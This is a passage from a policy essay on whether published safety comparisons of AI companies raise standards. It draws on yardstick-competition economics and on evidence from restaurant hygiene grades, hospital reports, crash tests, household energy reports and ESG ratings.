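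Levelling can reduce total harm even when the average safety level stays the same. Suppose each company's expected harm is 1 divided by its safety level. Moving from levels of 2, 4 and 9 to 3.5, 4.5 and 7 cuts total harm by about a quarter, because a given improvement in safety prevents the most harm at the least safe company. But if the safest company also has the most dangerous model, so that its harm counts ten times as much, the same move slightly increases the total.

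### When the comparer sees only text

Suppose outsiders can read companies' frameworks but can't see their practices, and companies are penalised only for falling below the average. Each company would by default describe what it does, but those below the average edit their texts towards it by the same formula. The texts then score 4, 5 and 9, which raises the published average from 5 to 6, but practices stay at 2, 4 and 9, so no company is safer.

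Practice follows the text only if a gap between them can hurt the company, for instance because an employee might expose it or a court might enforce the text. If the model gives this gap the same kind of penalty as distance from the average, the texts go to about 5.1, 5.7 and 9, and practice rises to about 3.5, 4.9 and 9. Even a moderate chance of exposure leads companies to match some of their better wording with better conduct, although the two lowest companies still promise more than they do.

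### Paying firms by comparison

The leader doesn't improve in any of these cases. A company at 9 that already beats the average has no reason to reach 10. For a real race to the top, the leader would have to gain from every further step ahead.

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, designed a reward of this sort for regulated monopolies, which have little reason to cut their costs. Each firm's price depends on the costs of similar firms elsewhere. Suppose three hospitals treat the same illness for $8,000, $10,000 and $12,000, and each receives the average cost of the other two. The cheapest hospital receives $11,000 and keeps $3,000. If it saves another $1,000, it keeps that too, because its own costs don't affect its price. The most expensive hospital receives $9,000 and loses $3,000, but it has just as much reason to save, because every dollar it saves reduces its loss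 by a dollar. Shleifer found that each firm then cuts its costs by the amount that is best for society.

In the small model, this means replacing the penalty with a payment for each point a company is above the average and an equal charge for each point it is below. If the rate is 1, the levels become 3, 5 and 10. Every company improves, including the leader, and the gaps between them don't change.

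The American government has used something close to this since 1983 for Medicare, its health insurance mainly for older people. Hospitals receive a flat rate for each admission, based on the nationwide average cost for that type of diagnosis (Tangerås, 2002, *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*). The average Medicare patient's hospital stay fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, though the reform came partway through that period.

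Tangerås calls benchmarking a less formal relative of yardstick competition, and the lack of formality matters a great deal for AI companies. Medicare pays hospitals by a formula, and accountants can check their costs. Nobody pays an AI company for leading in safety, and the scores depend on judgement. Shleifer's scheme can handle differences between firms only if the regulator can observe them, and outsiders can't easily observe how dangerous a company's unreleased models are. Firms can also defeat such a scheme by tacitly agreeing not to outdo each other.

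### Holding back to avoid a harder target

What economists call the "ratchet effect" can keep standards from rising, because producers hold back when good performance would raise their future targets. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) studies enterprises whose planners use this year's performance to set next year's target. A factory with a target of 100 units that could make 120 would earn a bonus for making 120, but its target might then stay at 120 permanently. It may prefer to make 105.

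A company that strengthens its safety framework is in a similar position, because it gets praise once and critics then judge it against the stronger promise. Anthropic could disappoint people by dropping its early pause commitment, but a company that never made one could not disappoint them in this way. When outsiders punish retreat more harshly, they protect existing gains better but also give a cautious company more reason not to promise anything new.

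Judging companies against their peers should ease this problem, since a company's own progress then has less effect on its future target. Some of the problem remains in a small field, because a third of any company's improvement goes into the average when there are three companies, and a twelfth when there are twelve. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found in experiments that people held back substantially when high output could bring tougher requirements or lower pay, and that this nearly disappeared once there was competition in the labour market. This gives some hope that rivalry weakens the effect, but competition for workers is quite different from a published safety table.

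### When silence counts against a company

Comparison requires information, and companies hold most of it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why they might volunteer it. In its example, a seller has a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples, and may stay silent about the contents but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Every seller with something in the box therefore does better by stating the full number.

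In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal several facts. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

By this logic, an AI company with fairly good safety results should publish them to distinguish itself from worse ones. The next best should then publish too, and so on down to the last. Yet some of the Seoul signatories still had no published framework at the end of 2025. Either their customers don't care enough to infer that companies that don't publish have worse results, or some other condition of the argument doesn't hold.

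Several of these conditions look doubtful for AI companies. Grossman assumes that statements are easy to make and verify, and that buyers know the seller knows the answer. A count of apples is easy to verify, but a doctor's claim to be the best in the world is not, and "our safeguards are robust" is closer to the doctor's claim. When a company reports no test result, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding one or never ran the test. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is much harder than checking a single fact.

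A company may also have a good reason to stay silent. For example, details of a bioweapons test could help an attacker. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) treats all such reasons as a cost that only the company observes. When readers can't tell whether a silent company has poor results or a high cost of disclosure, they can't safely assume the worst, so a company with poor results can hide them by staying silent.

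Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes how AI suppliers can do the same by advertising flattering test scores while saying less about limitations and safety risks. A fixed list of questions is a partial remedy. If a comparer asks every company the same 100 questions and publishes any unanswered ones as blanks, the companies no longer choose which facts readers see, and a missing answer is easy to notice. This may be the most useful thing a comparison does, and it doesn't require ranking the companies.

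### Effort moves to what outsiders measure

In the text-only case above, safety practice did not change. It could also get worse, because the people who polish documents may be the ones who would otherwise have tested safeguards.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing. If a factory pays by the piece, workers may neglect quality or wear out shared machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding one task weakens as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure. A fixed wage can be best, even when one task is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to pay.

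Medicare's hospital payments raised the same worry, since they rewarded lower costs but not better care. Tangerås describes the evidence on quality as ambiguous, partly because a flat rate per patient also gives hospitals a reason to attract patients by treating them well. The distortion is therefore a risk to check for, but other incentives may offset it.

For AI companies, the result is a reason not to attach large rewards to a score that covers only published text. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest limiting the damage by giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. If policy staff write the framework and security engineers have their own time and budget, competing over the framework's wording need not take resources from security. At a small company where the same few people do both jobs, it probably would take time away from security work.

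### What the model leaves out

The model holds each company's v fixed, but comparison may change it. A company might learn from a rival's report that a safeguard is cheaper than it had thought, and would then want more safety even if nobody were watching. Markets also affect v. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that build competing products on one provider's language model. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the provider may invest too little because others capture part of the benefit. Most companies with frameworks are providers, so the result about underinvestment is the relevant one for them.

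The model also doesn't allow new companies to enter. Suppose a fourth company with a v of 1 joins the three, and companies are penalized for being either above or below the average. The average falls from 5 to 4, and the leader falls from 7 to 6.5, although its own views haven't changed. A careless newcomer can lower other companies' standards as well as the average score.

Safety also has more than one dimension. A company could have excellent filters for questions about weapons but poor protection for its model weights. If a single score combines the two, the company can keep its rank while shifting effort to whichever costs less, even if the other matters more.

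The most serious omission is the race to build more capable models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety, and that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. In such a race, a table showing that a rival is close behind could lower every company's v.

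Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at its own steady pace. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, and the leading firm holds back out of self-interest when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal progress, because one could build a large lead before the other responded. Publishing what companies have built internally might therefore help them slow down together, even if nobody graded their safeguards.

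## Natural experiments: published grades for restaurants, hospitals and cars

In the small model, comparison can raise or lower standards. To learn which it does in practice, researchers need published grades that cover only some organisations or that began on a known date. Nobody has such data for AI companies, but researchers do have it for restaurants, hospitals and cars.

It matters a good deal whether a study measured scores or actual harm. A restaurant's hygiene score is meant to indicate the chance that a meal there will make someone ill, but the score can improve while the chance stays the same. Scores are easy to study because the graders already produce them. Data on harm are scarcer and noisier, and they led to errors in the best-known study in this field.

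### Hygiene cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their inspection results, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but now they left a graded card to display in the window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, a score in the 80s a B and a score in the 70s a C.

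*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used the county's inspections from 1996 to 1998 and matched 13,544 restaurants to tax records of their revenue. The average score rose from about 75 to 90, but much of the rise came from changes in how inspectors deducted points. After allowing for these changes, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or about 5%.

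Customers responded to the grades. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its score did. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C.

Some cities in the county were slow to make display compulsory, so for some months restaurants there could choose whether to show their grade cards. Their scores still rose by 3.25 points. B and C restaurants in these cities earned about as much as they would have with an A, so customers apparently didn't assume the worst when a card was missing, although Grossman's argument about the closed box of apples predicts that they would. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers thought the inspector hadn't visited yet. An AI company that publishes nothing may benefit from a similar misunderstanding.

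The cards also changed how inspectors scored restaurants. Scores had been spread smoothly, but after January 1998 they clustered at exactly 90, the minimum for an A, probably because inspectors overlooked a small violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Still, some of the improvement in kitchens was probably real. Building faults such as poor ventilation fell by 19%, and inspectors can't easily ignore those because the next inspector will see them too.

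Jin and Leslie checked whether fewer people fell ill by counting hospital admissions for illnesses that usually come from food. In 1998 these admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. If Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the rest of the state, the cards caused the difference. In their full analysis, Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison and estimated that compulsory cards reduced admissions for foodborne illnesses by about 20%.

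Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

### Why the fall in illness did not hold up

Ho and colleagues had also believed the result at first. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grading in Seattle, they found that hospital admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect, so they wondered how anyone had detected one in Los Angeles. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law. These records are much more complete. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles had about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, but about 1,700 laboratory-confirmed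 cases.

One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state, peaking around 1994. The main cause was contaminated eggs, apparently from one large ranch, and producers responded with testing and vaccination. Illness then fell for years across Southern California, including in places that did not grade restaurants. In 1998, when Los Angeles introduced its grade cards, reported salmonella fell by about 20% there and about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

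Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so it had no comparable fall. The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, so it attributed the end of the outbreak to the cards. Ho and colleagues ran a placebo test, applying the original method to the other southern counties as if they had introduced cards in 1998, and found an "effect" of about the same size.

The original statistical model also wrongly assumed that food-related illnesses and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. With this error corrected and Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect was close to zero.

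Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, in an article with the same title, that the decline was still pronounced when compared with northern and central California. They accepted that Los Angeles did no better than the rest of southern California, but suggested that its grade cards might have improved restaurants across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline began in 1994, four years before the cards were introduced. They also argued that any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and then spread slowly, since inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, but the model shows effects of the same size across the whole region within the first quarter of 1998.

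The outbreak is a much better explanation. The cards may still have prevented a modest amount of illness, because the corrected estimate is imprecise. For compulsory cards in the original five years, its margin of error runs from a fall of nearly a fifth to a rise of about a fifth. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. There is therefore good evidence that published grades changed scores and customers' behaviour, but no reliable evidence that they made diners healthier.

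Nobody re-examined the finding for nearly 15 years, even though governments count illnesses. AI safety has no equivalent of the salmonella register, so a similar mistake about AI companies' grades could last even longer.

Results elsewhere have been mixed. *Fudging the nudge* (Ho, 2012) found uniform grade inflation in San Diego and noisy, inconsistent scoring in New York. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review site Yelp in San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. When Yelp added a prominent warning for the worst restaurants, intentions fell by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one warning became less likely to get another. This last effect is again a change in inspection results, and the study did not measure illness.

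### Hospitals that learned their scores in public or in private

A comparison tells an organisation how it is doing and also tells everyone else. An experiment in Wisconsin separated the two.

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers that buys health care together, published ratings of 24 hospitals in southern Wisconsin. Based on deaths and complications, it rated each hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected. The report listed the best hospitals at the top. The Alliance had it inserted in the local newspaper, and employers sent it to workers' homes. For *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003), Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler randomly divided the state's other 98 general hospitals into two groups. Each hospital in one group received a private report on its own performance, while those in the other received nothing.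 After the researchers dropped a few hospitals with poor data, 115 remained across all three groups.

Nine months later, the researchers asked the hospitals what they were doing to improve. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) then examined whether patients had done better over two years. The results were clearest in obstetrics, where the original scores had varied most.

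| Obstetrics | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of improvement activities, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low-scoring hospitals working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low-scoring hospitals still worse than expected two years later | 1 of 8 | 10 of 15 | 7 of 12 |

Hospitals reported the first two rows themselves. The last row comes from patient records and is close to the harm that matters. A hospital with a bad score one year will often do better the next by luck alone, but luck should have helped all three groups about equally. Hospitals that received private reports had the same information about their own obstetric care as those whose reports were public, but most of them did much less in response.

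This is the best evidence in favour of publishing comparisons, but it has weaknesses. The researchers could not assign hospitals to the public group at random, because the Alliance had chosen its own region, and its earlier efforts may have made hospitals there readier to respond. The sample was also small. In a second analysis that took account of hospital size, the public and private groups improved by about the same amount. The public group came out ahead only when Hibbard and colleagues removed one large hospital that had got worse after appearing in the public report. Results for heart care also favoured the public group, but could have been due to chance.

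Some of the improvement might also have come from changes in how hospitals record complications, rather than from better care, since the scores depend on those records. When the researchers asked hospitals in the public report how their scores would rise, 62% mentioned better care, and 15% expected to improve only through changes in recording.

Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and found that patients did not move from low-rated hospitals to high-rated ones, so losing patients was not what made hospitals improve. Most local doctors worked with only one hospital, so switching hospitals usually meant changing doctors too. The public report did affect reputations, however. Even two years later, people who had come across it were better at naming the good and bad hospitals. Hospital managers had expected the report to affect their hospitals' public image but not their share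 of patients.

So safety grades could affect AI companies even without evidence that customers choose models by them. An AI company might care what its staff, its peers and journalists think, as the hospitals seem to have done. It also doesn't need to respect the grader to act on the grades. Staff at the hospitals in the public report thought it less valid than staff elsewhere did, and staff at the lowest-scoring hospitals thought it least valid, but their hospitals still worked to improve their care.

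### Surgeons who could choose their patients

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Surgeons can lower their rates by operating better or by declining the patients most likely to die. The reports adjusted for how ill patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?*, using national data on Medicare patients. They included everyone at risk of needing heart surgery, even those who never had it. If they had counted only patients who had an operation, turning away the sickest would have looked like an improvement in surgery.

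Dranove and colleagues found that the reports improved the match between patients and hospitals, with more of the sicker patients going to teaching hospitals. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* notes that these hospitals may be better equipped for complex cases. But the reports also led doctors and hospitals to select their patients. The researchers concluded that, on balance, the reports led to more spending and worse health, particularly for sicker patients, at least in the short run.

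Public reporting helped mothers in Wisconsin but harmed heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania. One plausible reason for the difference is that a maternity ward can't easily turn away a woman in labour, whereas a surgeon can often recommend against a bypass. The bypass reports also left out patients who didn't have the operation.

AI companies have more freedom than surgeons to shape what gets graded. They can often choose which version of a model to test, how rigorously to test it and which results to publish. If a comparison rewards low rates of dangerous behaviour, the simplest way for a company to score well may be to run an easier test. Rewarding thorough testing, whatever the result, would reduce that temptation.

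### Crash tests that makers learned to pass

Car makers have less control over which car gets tested than surgeons have over which patients they treat, because testers can buy a car from a dealer. But car makers can still design their cars to do well on the test.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, began rating cars in 1995 on a frontal crash test in which 40% of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Few early models did well, but eventually almost every new car earned the top rating, "good", so the ratings no longer distinguished between them.

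In 2012 the Institute added the small-overlap test, in which only a quarter of the front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at the same speed. This resembles clipping a tree or the corner of an oncoming car. Such a crash is harder to withstand because the force misses the main beams that absorb a frontal crash, and can drive the front wheel back towards the driver's feet. Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, only three earned a "good" or "acceptable" rating. Makers then began redesigning their cars, and ratings rose quickly.

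In 2016 the Institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side. It chose seven small sport utility vehicles with a "good" rating on the driver's side, and only one, the Hyundai Tucson, did equally well on the passenger's side. The Toyota RAV4 would have rated "poor", with the structure pushed about 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side. Some makers had strengthened only the side the Institute tested. Most of the seven looked much the same on both sides, so inspecting them would not have reliably replaced a crash test.

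Protecting the driver first was at least partly reasonable, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no front passenger. The Institute had encouraged carmakers to do this if it brought improvements sooner. But several years later, many passengers still lacked the protection that a buyer might have inferred from the rating.

The Institute began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017 and made them a condition of its highest award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars it rated were "good", but they were a different class of vehicle from the seven in the earlier trial, so comparing the two sets of results gives only a rough measure of the improvement. The RAV4 is a fairer comparison because it is the same model before and after, and it earned a "good" rating on the passenger side after its redesign for 2019.

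When Euro NCAP, a European car safety testing programme backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published its first results in 1997, car makers complained that no car could ever earn four stars. Volvo did so within months, and Renault earned the first five-star rating in 2001. The programme kept adding requirements as cars improved. The Fiat Punto, for example, earned five stars in 2005 but none when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017, when it was still on sale with much the same design.

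These scores track real injuries. The Institute has reported that drivers of cars rated "good" in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, Lie and Tingvall (2002) used Swedish police records of two-car collisions and found that the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 30% lower in cars with three or four stars than in cars with two stars or no rating.

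It is harder to show that the ratings caused the improvement. Regulations became stricter and technology got cheaper over the same years, and there is no country with unrated car makers to compare against. The passenger-side results are stronger evidence than the general trend. Makers knew how to protect both sides, but many fully protected only the side that was tested, which is hard to explain unless they were responding to the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on measuring only some tasks would also predict this pattern.

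### Households that used less than their neighbours

All the studies so far concern poor performers catching up. In the model, an organisation that learns it is ahead might also relax. The classic evidence for this comes from electricity meters.

For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues left messages on the doors of about 290 homes in San Marcos, California, giving each household's electricity use and the average for its neighbours. Households above the average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, while those below it increased theirs by 0.89. Both groups moved towards the average, and the increase among the lower users cancelled much of the saving.

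The researchers chose half the homes at random and added a hand-drawn face to their message, smiling if the household had used less than average and frowning if it had used more. Households that got the smile kept using about the same amount, while those that got the frown cut back more than heavy users who saw only the figures.

Part of the convergence could be chance, because a household that uses little electricity in one fortnight will often use more in the next. But chance should have affected the homes that received smiling faces just as much. Random assignment therefore supports the claim that approval kept the thrifty households' use low, though it leaves some doubt about how much the comparison alone had changed it.

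*Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (Allcott, 2011) analysed much larger later trials, covering about 600,000 homes across the United States. The company Opower sent households reports that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and praised efficient homes. Average use fell by about 2%. The heaviest users cut theirs by around 6%, and the lightest users barely changed. Since the reports always praised efficient homes, these trials can't show what would have happened without the praise, but they show that a comparison can lower average use without leading the lightest users to use more.

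The household result applies only partly to companies. A household learns its position privately, has no rivals and saves money by using less. Leading on safety usually costs a company money, and a competitor may profit if the company keeps spending it. A smiling face costs nothing to send, but it probably wouldn't persuade a board to accept a three-month delay. Some employees do care about their professional standing, though, and praise for a safety team may help it argue for its budget.

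Wisconsin's hospital reports provide a small test of whether organisations with decent scores relax when they see others doing worse. Of the 20 hospitals with obstetric scores in the public report, only one (5%) got significantly worse, compared with 14% of those that received a private report. The public report also highlighted its top performers in colour, which is a kind of approval. The ratings had only three levels, though, so a hospital could have eased off slightly without its rating changing.

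The household study gives people who compare AI companies another reason not to publish an average on its own. They could also say explicitly that being above average is good. In the model, this reduces the penalty for standing out by being stricter.

### When published grades changed real outcomes

The strongest cases are the Wisconsin maternity wards and, less certainly, cars. In both, the graders measured something close to the harm: complications in patients and the forces on a crash-test dummy. Hygiene scores measure harm less directly, because a kitchen can lose points for a dirty toilet that makes nobody ill, and inspectors can miss contaminated eggs if the counter is clean. The text of an AI company's safety framework is an even less direct measure.

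Published grades for heart surgery measured deaths directly, but doctors could still improve their figures without improving care, and the sickest patients suffered for it. A grade works better when real improvement is the easiest way to raise it. Graders can seldom arrange this in advance, so they need a way to find out how people earned their grades. Dranove and colleagues did this by tracking patients who did not have surgery, and the Institute did it by crashing cars on the side that its ratings had not tested.

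Outsiders can similarly test a released AI model by trying attacks that its developer didn't mention. But they can't test the developer's internal security or its decisions about when to pause unless the company gives them access.

Hibbard and colleagues think a report also needs to circulate widely, show at a glance who did best and worst, and come with the expectation of another within a year or two. That expectation may be enough for a while, since the hospitals were told to expect a second report and the Alliance had still not published one when the researchers returned. Comparisons of AI companies are published repeatedly and show the best and worst at a glance, but they have a much narrower readership than the hospital report, which was a free insert in the local paper.

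Low performers also have to know what to fix. Wisconsin's hospitals could trace much of their poor obstetric score to bleeding after birth, and they worked on reducing it. In a later Wisconsin programme for groups of doctors, performance improved in many areas, but the groups told researchers they could act on only some of the published measures and had to set priorities, according to the Commonwealth Fund. An AI company facing dozens of indicators will also have to choose, and may well start with those that are cheapest to improve.

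Finally, the car testers kept changing the test. Without the small-overlap crash test, almost every car would have kept its top rating, and the ratings would have given makers little reason to make cars safer. But changing the test also changes what a score means, so a buyer who saw the Punto fall from five stars to none could easily have concluded that Fiat had made the car worse.

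## Corporate responsibility ratings and industry self-regulation

Since the 1980s, rating agencies have graded companies on how they treat the environment, their workers and the public, mostly for investors who want to avoid the worst of them. These environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings cover a whole company, while hygiene cards and crash tests cover one kitchen or one car. ESG ratings are closer to the Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies than a restaurant grade is, because they also combine written policies, disclosures and conduct into one grade.

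### Which companies improve after a rating

Much of the evidence concerns one American agency, KLD, which began rating companies in about 1990. Its analysts used public documents, news reports and conversations with managers to give companies "strengths", such as a recycling programme, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste. In 2001 and 2003 KLD extended its ratings to thousands more companies, which it chose by stock market value. This helps researchers because a company's environmental record didn't affect whether it was added.

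In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected companies with poor ratings to respond most, especially where improvement was cheap or would bring larger benefits. They studied toxic emissions, which American factories must report to the government. Newly rated companies with poor ratings cut their emissions more than both unrated companies and companies with better ratings.

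A company might also respond to its competitors' ratings. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) tested this in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, using data on 252 companies between 2000 and 2004. They treated companies as peers if their official filings described similar products, and checked whether a company polluted less once KLD had rated more of its peers. On average, each additional percentage point of rated peers went with emissions about 6.6% lower. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, which would mean that ten more points halve a company's emissions. The calculation uses logarithms, which make any fall to zero look enormous, and some companies reported no emissions.

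The response also depended on the company's own rating and on its industry.

| Company's own rating | Less regulated | Highly regulated | Less competitive | More competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No clear response | Cut emissions | No clear response | Cut emissions |
| Good, mixed or neutral | Cut emissions | Cut emissions | Cut emissions | Cut emissions |
| Unrated | No clear response | Cut emissions | No clear response | No clear response |

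The companies that most needed to improve responded to their peers' ratings only in industries where a regulator or competitors could make a bad rating damaging. Sharkey and Bromley call these differences between industries preliminary, since companies were not randomly assigned to industries. Still, the differences suggest that published ratings work better alongside regulation than as a substitute for it.

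It isn't obvious which of the study's categories frontier AI belongs in. Developers compete fiercely, but the study measured competition by how widely sales are spread among companies, and frontier AI would score low because a few developers have most of the sales. Regulation is only beginning. If the study's pattern holds for AI, lower-rated companies may have ignored their rivals' grades so far and may start to care about them as the new laws take effect.

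Unlike in the earlier study, companies with good, mixed or neutral ratings cut their emissions relative to unrated companies by at least as much as poorly rated companies did. There is therefore better evidence that poorly rated companies respond to a rating than that they respond more than other rated companies.

KLD's criticism of companies was more useful than its praise. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's "concerns" summarised a company's past environmental record fairly well, and that companies with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break more rules. Its "strengths" predicted neither pollution nor violations. A strength was often something a company had set up, such as a programme, while a concern was more often something that had gone wrong. Points given to AI companies for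 having a policy will probably also fail to predict how those companies behave.

Praise can even backfire. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes how companies reacted to some of KLD's first ratings, in the early 1990s. Companies rated as generous givers to charity then gave less, whereas the households in San Marcos whose notes carried a smiling face held steady. One plausible reason for the difference is that companies have shareholders. In the early 1990s many investors thought that a company's spare money belonged to them, and a public award for generosity showed them that some of it was going to charity. This corresponds to the market in the small model that penalises companies only for being above average.

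Investors could ask an AI company with the top safety grade to justify what it spends on safeguards, particularly if a rival has just released a better model. Safeguards that also protect the investors' money, such as security for the model weights, would be easier to justify than charitable giving, which rarely protects it.

Investors notice rankings. Thomas Lyon and Jay Shimshack studied *Newsweek*'s 2009 environmental ranking of the 500 largest American companies (Social Science Space, 2012). After its release, shares in the top 100 did 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points better than shares in the other 400. For a company worth $100 billion, that is a difference of $600 million to $1 billion, which is large enough to matter to its management. But this is a one-time change in the share price, and a safeguard may cost money every year. *Board reform versus profits* proposes that companies generally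 rank public ratings below their established profit goals. If that is right, a company's response to a bad grade will depend partly on how well its business is doing.

### Disclosing the harmless parts

Many ratings reward disclosure, but a company can disclose a great deal while leaving out what matters. Marquis and Toffel measured this in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, using data from Trucost, a firm that estimates which pollutants each company produces and how much damage each pollutant does.

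Marquis and Toffel give the example of a railway company that produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of the environmental damage, so the company looks more open than it is. They measure selective disclosure by subtracting the second percentage from the first, which gives the railway a score of 0.30. A company that published figures for only its most damaging pollutants would have a negative score.

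In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied thousands of companies in 46 countries and found that those that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed, even though they had more to hide. This was especially true in countries with many environmental groups, or with strong civil liberties and political rights. Their explanation is that campaigners and regulators watch the worst polluters most closely, so a misleading report is more likely to be caught and to harm the company's reputation. Companies listed on foreign stock exchanges, which usually require more openness, were also less selective.

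The number of environmental groups in a country made a difference for environmentally damaging companies but not for the average company. This fits the idea that scrutiny has to target particular companies to have an effect.

Another possible explanation is that companies in many countries were already under pressure to report greenhouse gases, which cause most of the environmental damage in industries such as steel and cement. A cement maker that published only its greenhouse gas emissions would still look unselective. The researchers compared companies within broad industries and allowed for whether a country had ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Companies that disclosed nothing also scored zero, the same as those that disclosed everything, but leaving out the ones that disclosed nothing barely changed the results.

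Applying the method to AI companies would mean weighting each question by the harm it concerns. A plain count would put a company that answers 80 of 100 questions about its models near the top, even if the 20 it left out were on security and internal use. Trucost could draw on research into the cost of a ton of each pollutant, but nobody has a comparable figure for a missing test result. The weights would therefore be guesses, though probably better than counting every question equally.

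### When the raters disagree

A company can respond to a rating only if it can tell what would improve it, which is harder when agencies disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading agencies' responsibility ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two agencies' ratings move together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. For credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, the correlation is 0.99.

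To find out why, they sorted all 709 of the agencies' indicators into 64 categories and split the disagreement into three sources:

- Measurement accounts for 56%. Two agencies both rate labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at the number of court cases that workers bring.
- Scope accounts for 38%. One agency counts lobbying and another ignores it.
- Weight accounts for 6%. Two agencies count the same things but differ on how important they are.

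Differences in weights explain only a small share of the agencies' disagreement, so changing the weights would do little to reduce it. This is surprising, because arguments about an index are often about its weights. Agreeing on a common list of topics would help more, but the agencies would still disagree about how well a company does on each topic, which was the largest source of disagreement.

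Some of the measurement problem comes from the raters. An agency that gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in the others too, whatever the other agencies find. This "rater effect" explains 15% of the variation in category scores. An analyst who already thinks of a company as responsible may interpret an ambiguous document favorably. The same could easily happen to an expert panel grading an AI company that several of its members admire or distrust. Having different people grade each domain, without seeing the other grades, would reduce the problem.

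Berg and colleagues argue that disagreement among rating agencies weakens a company's reason to improve, because the company gets mixed signals about which actions the market will reward. Managers may also pick one agency's rating and improve only what that agency counts. This supports Sauder and Espeland's point that having several business school rankings weakened each one.

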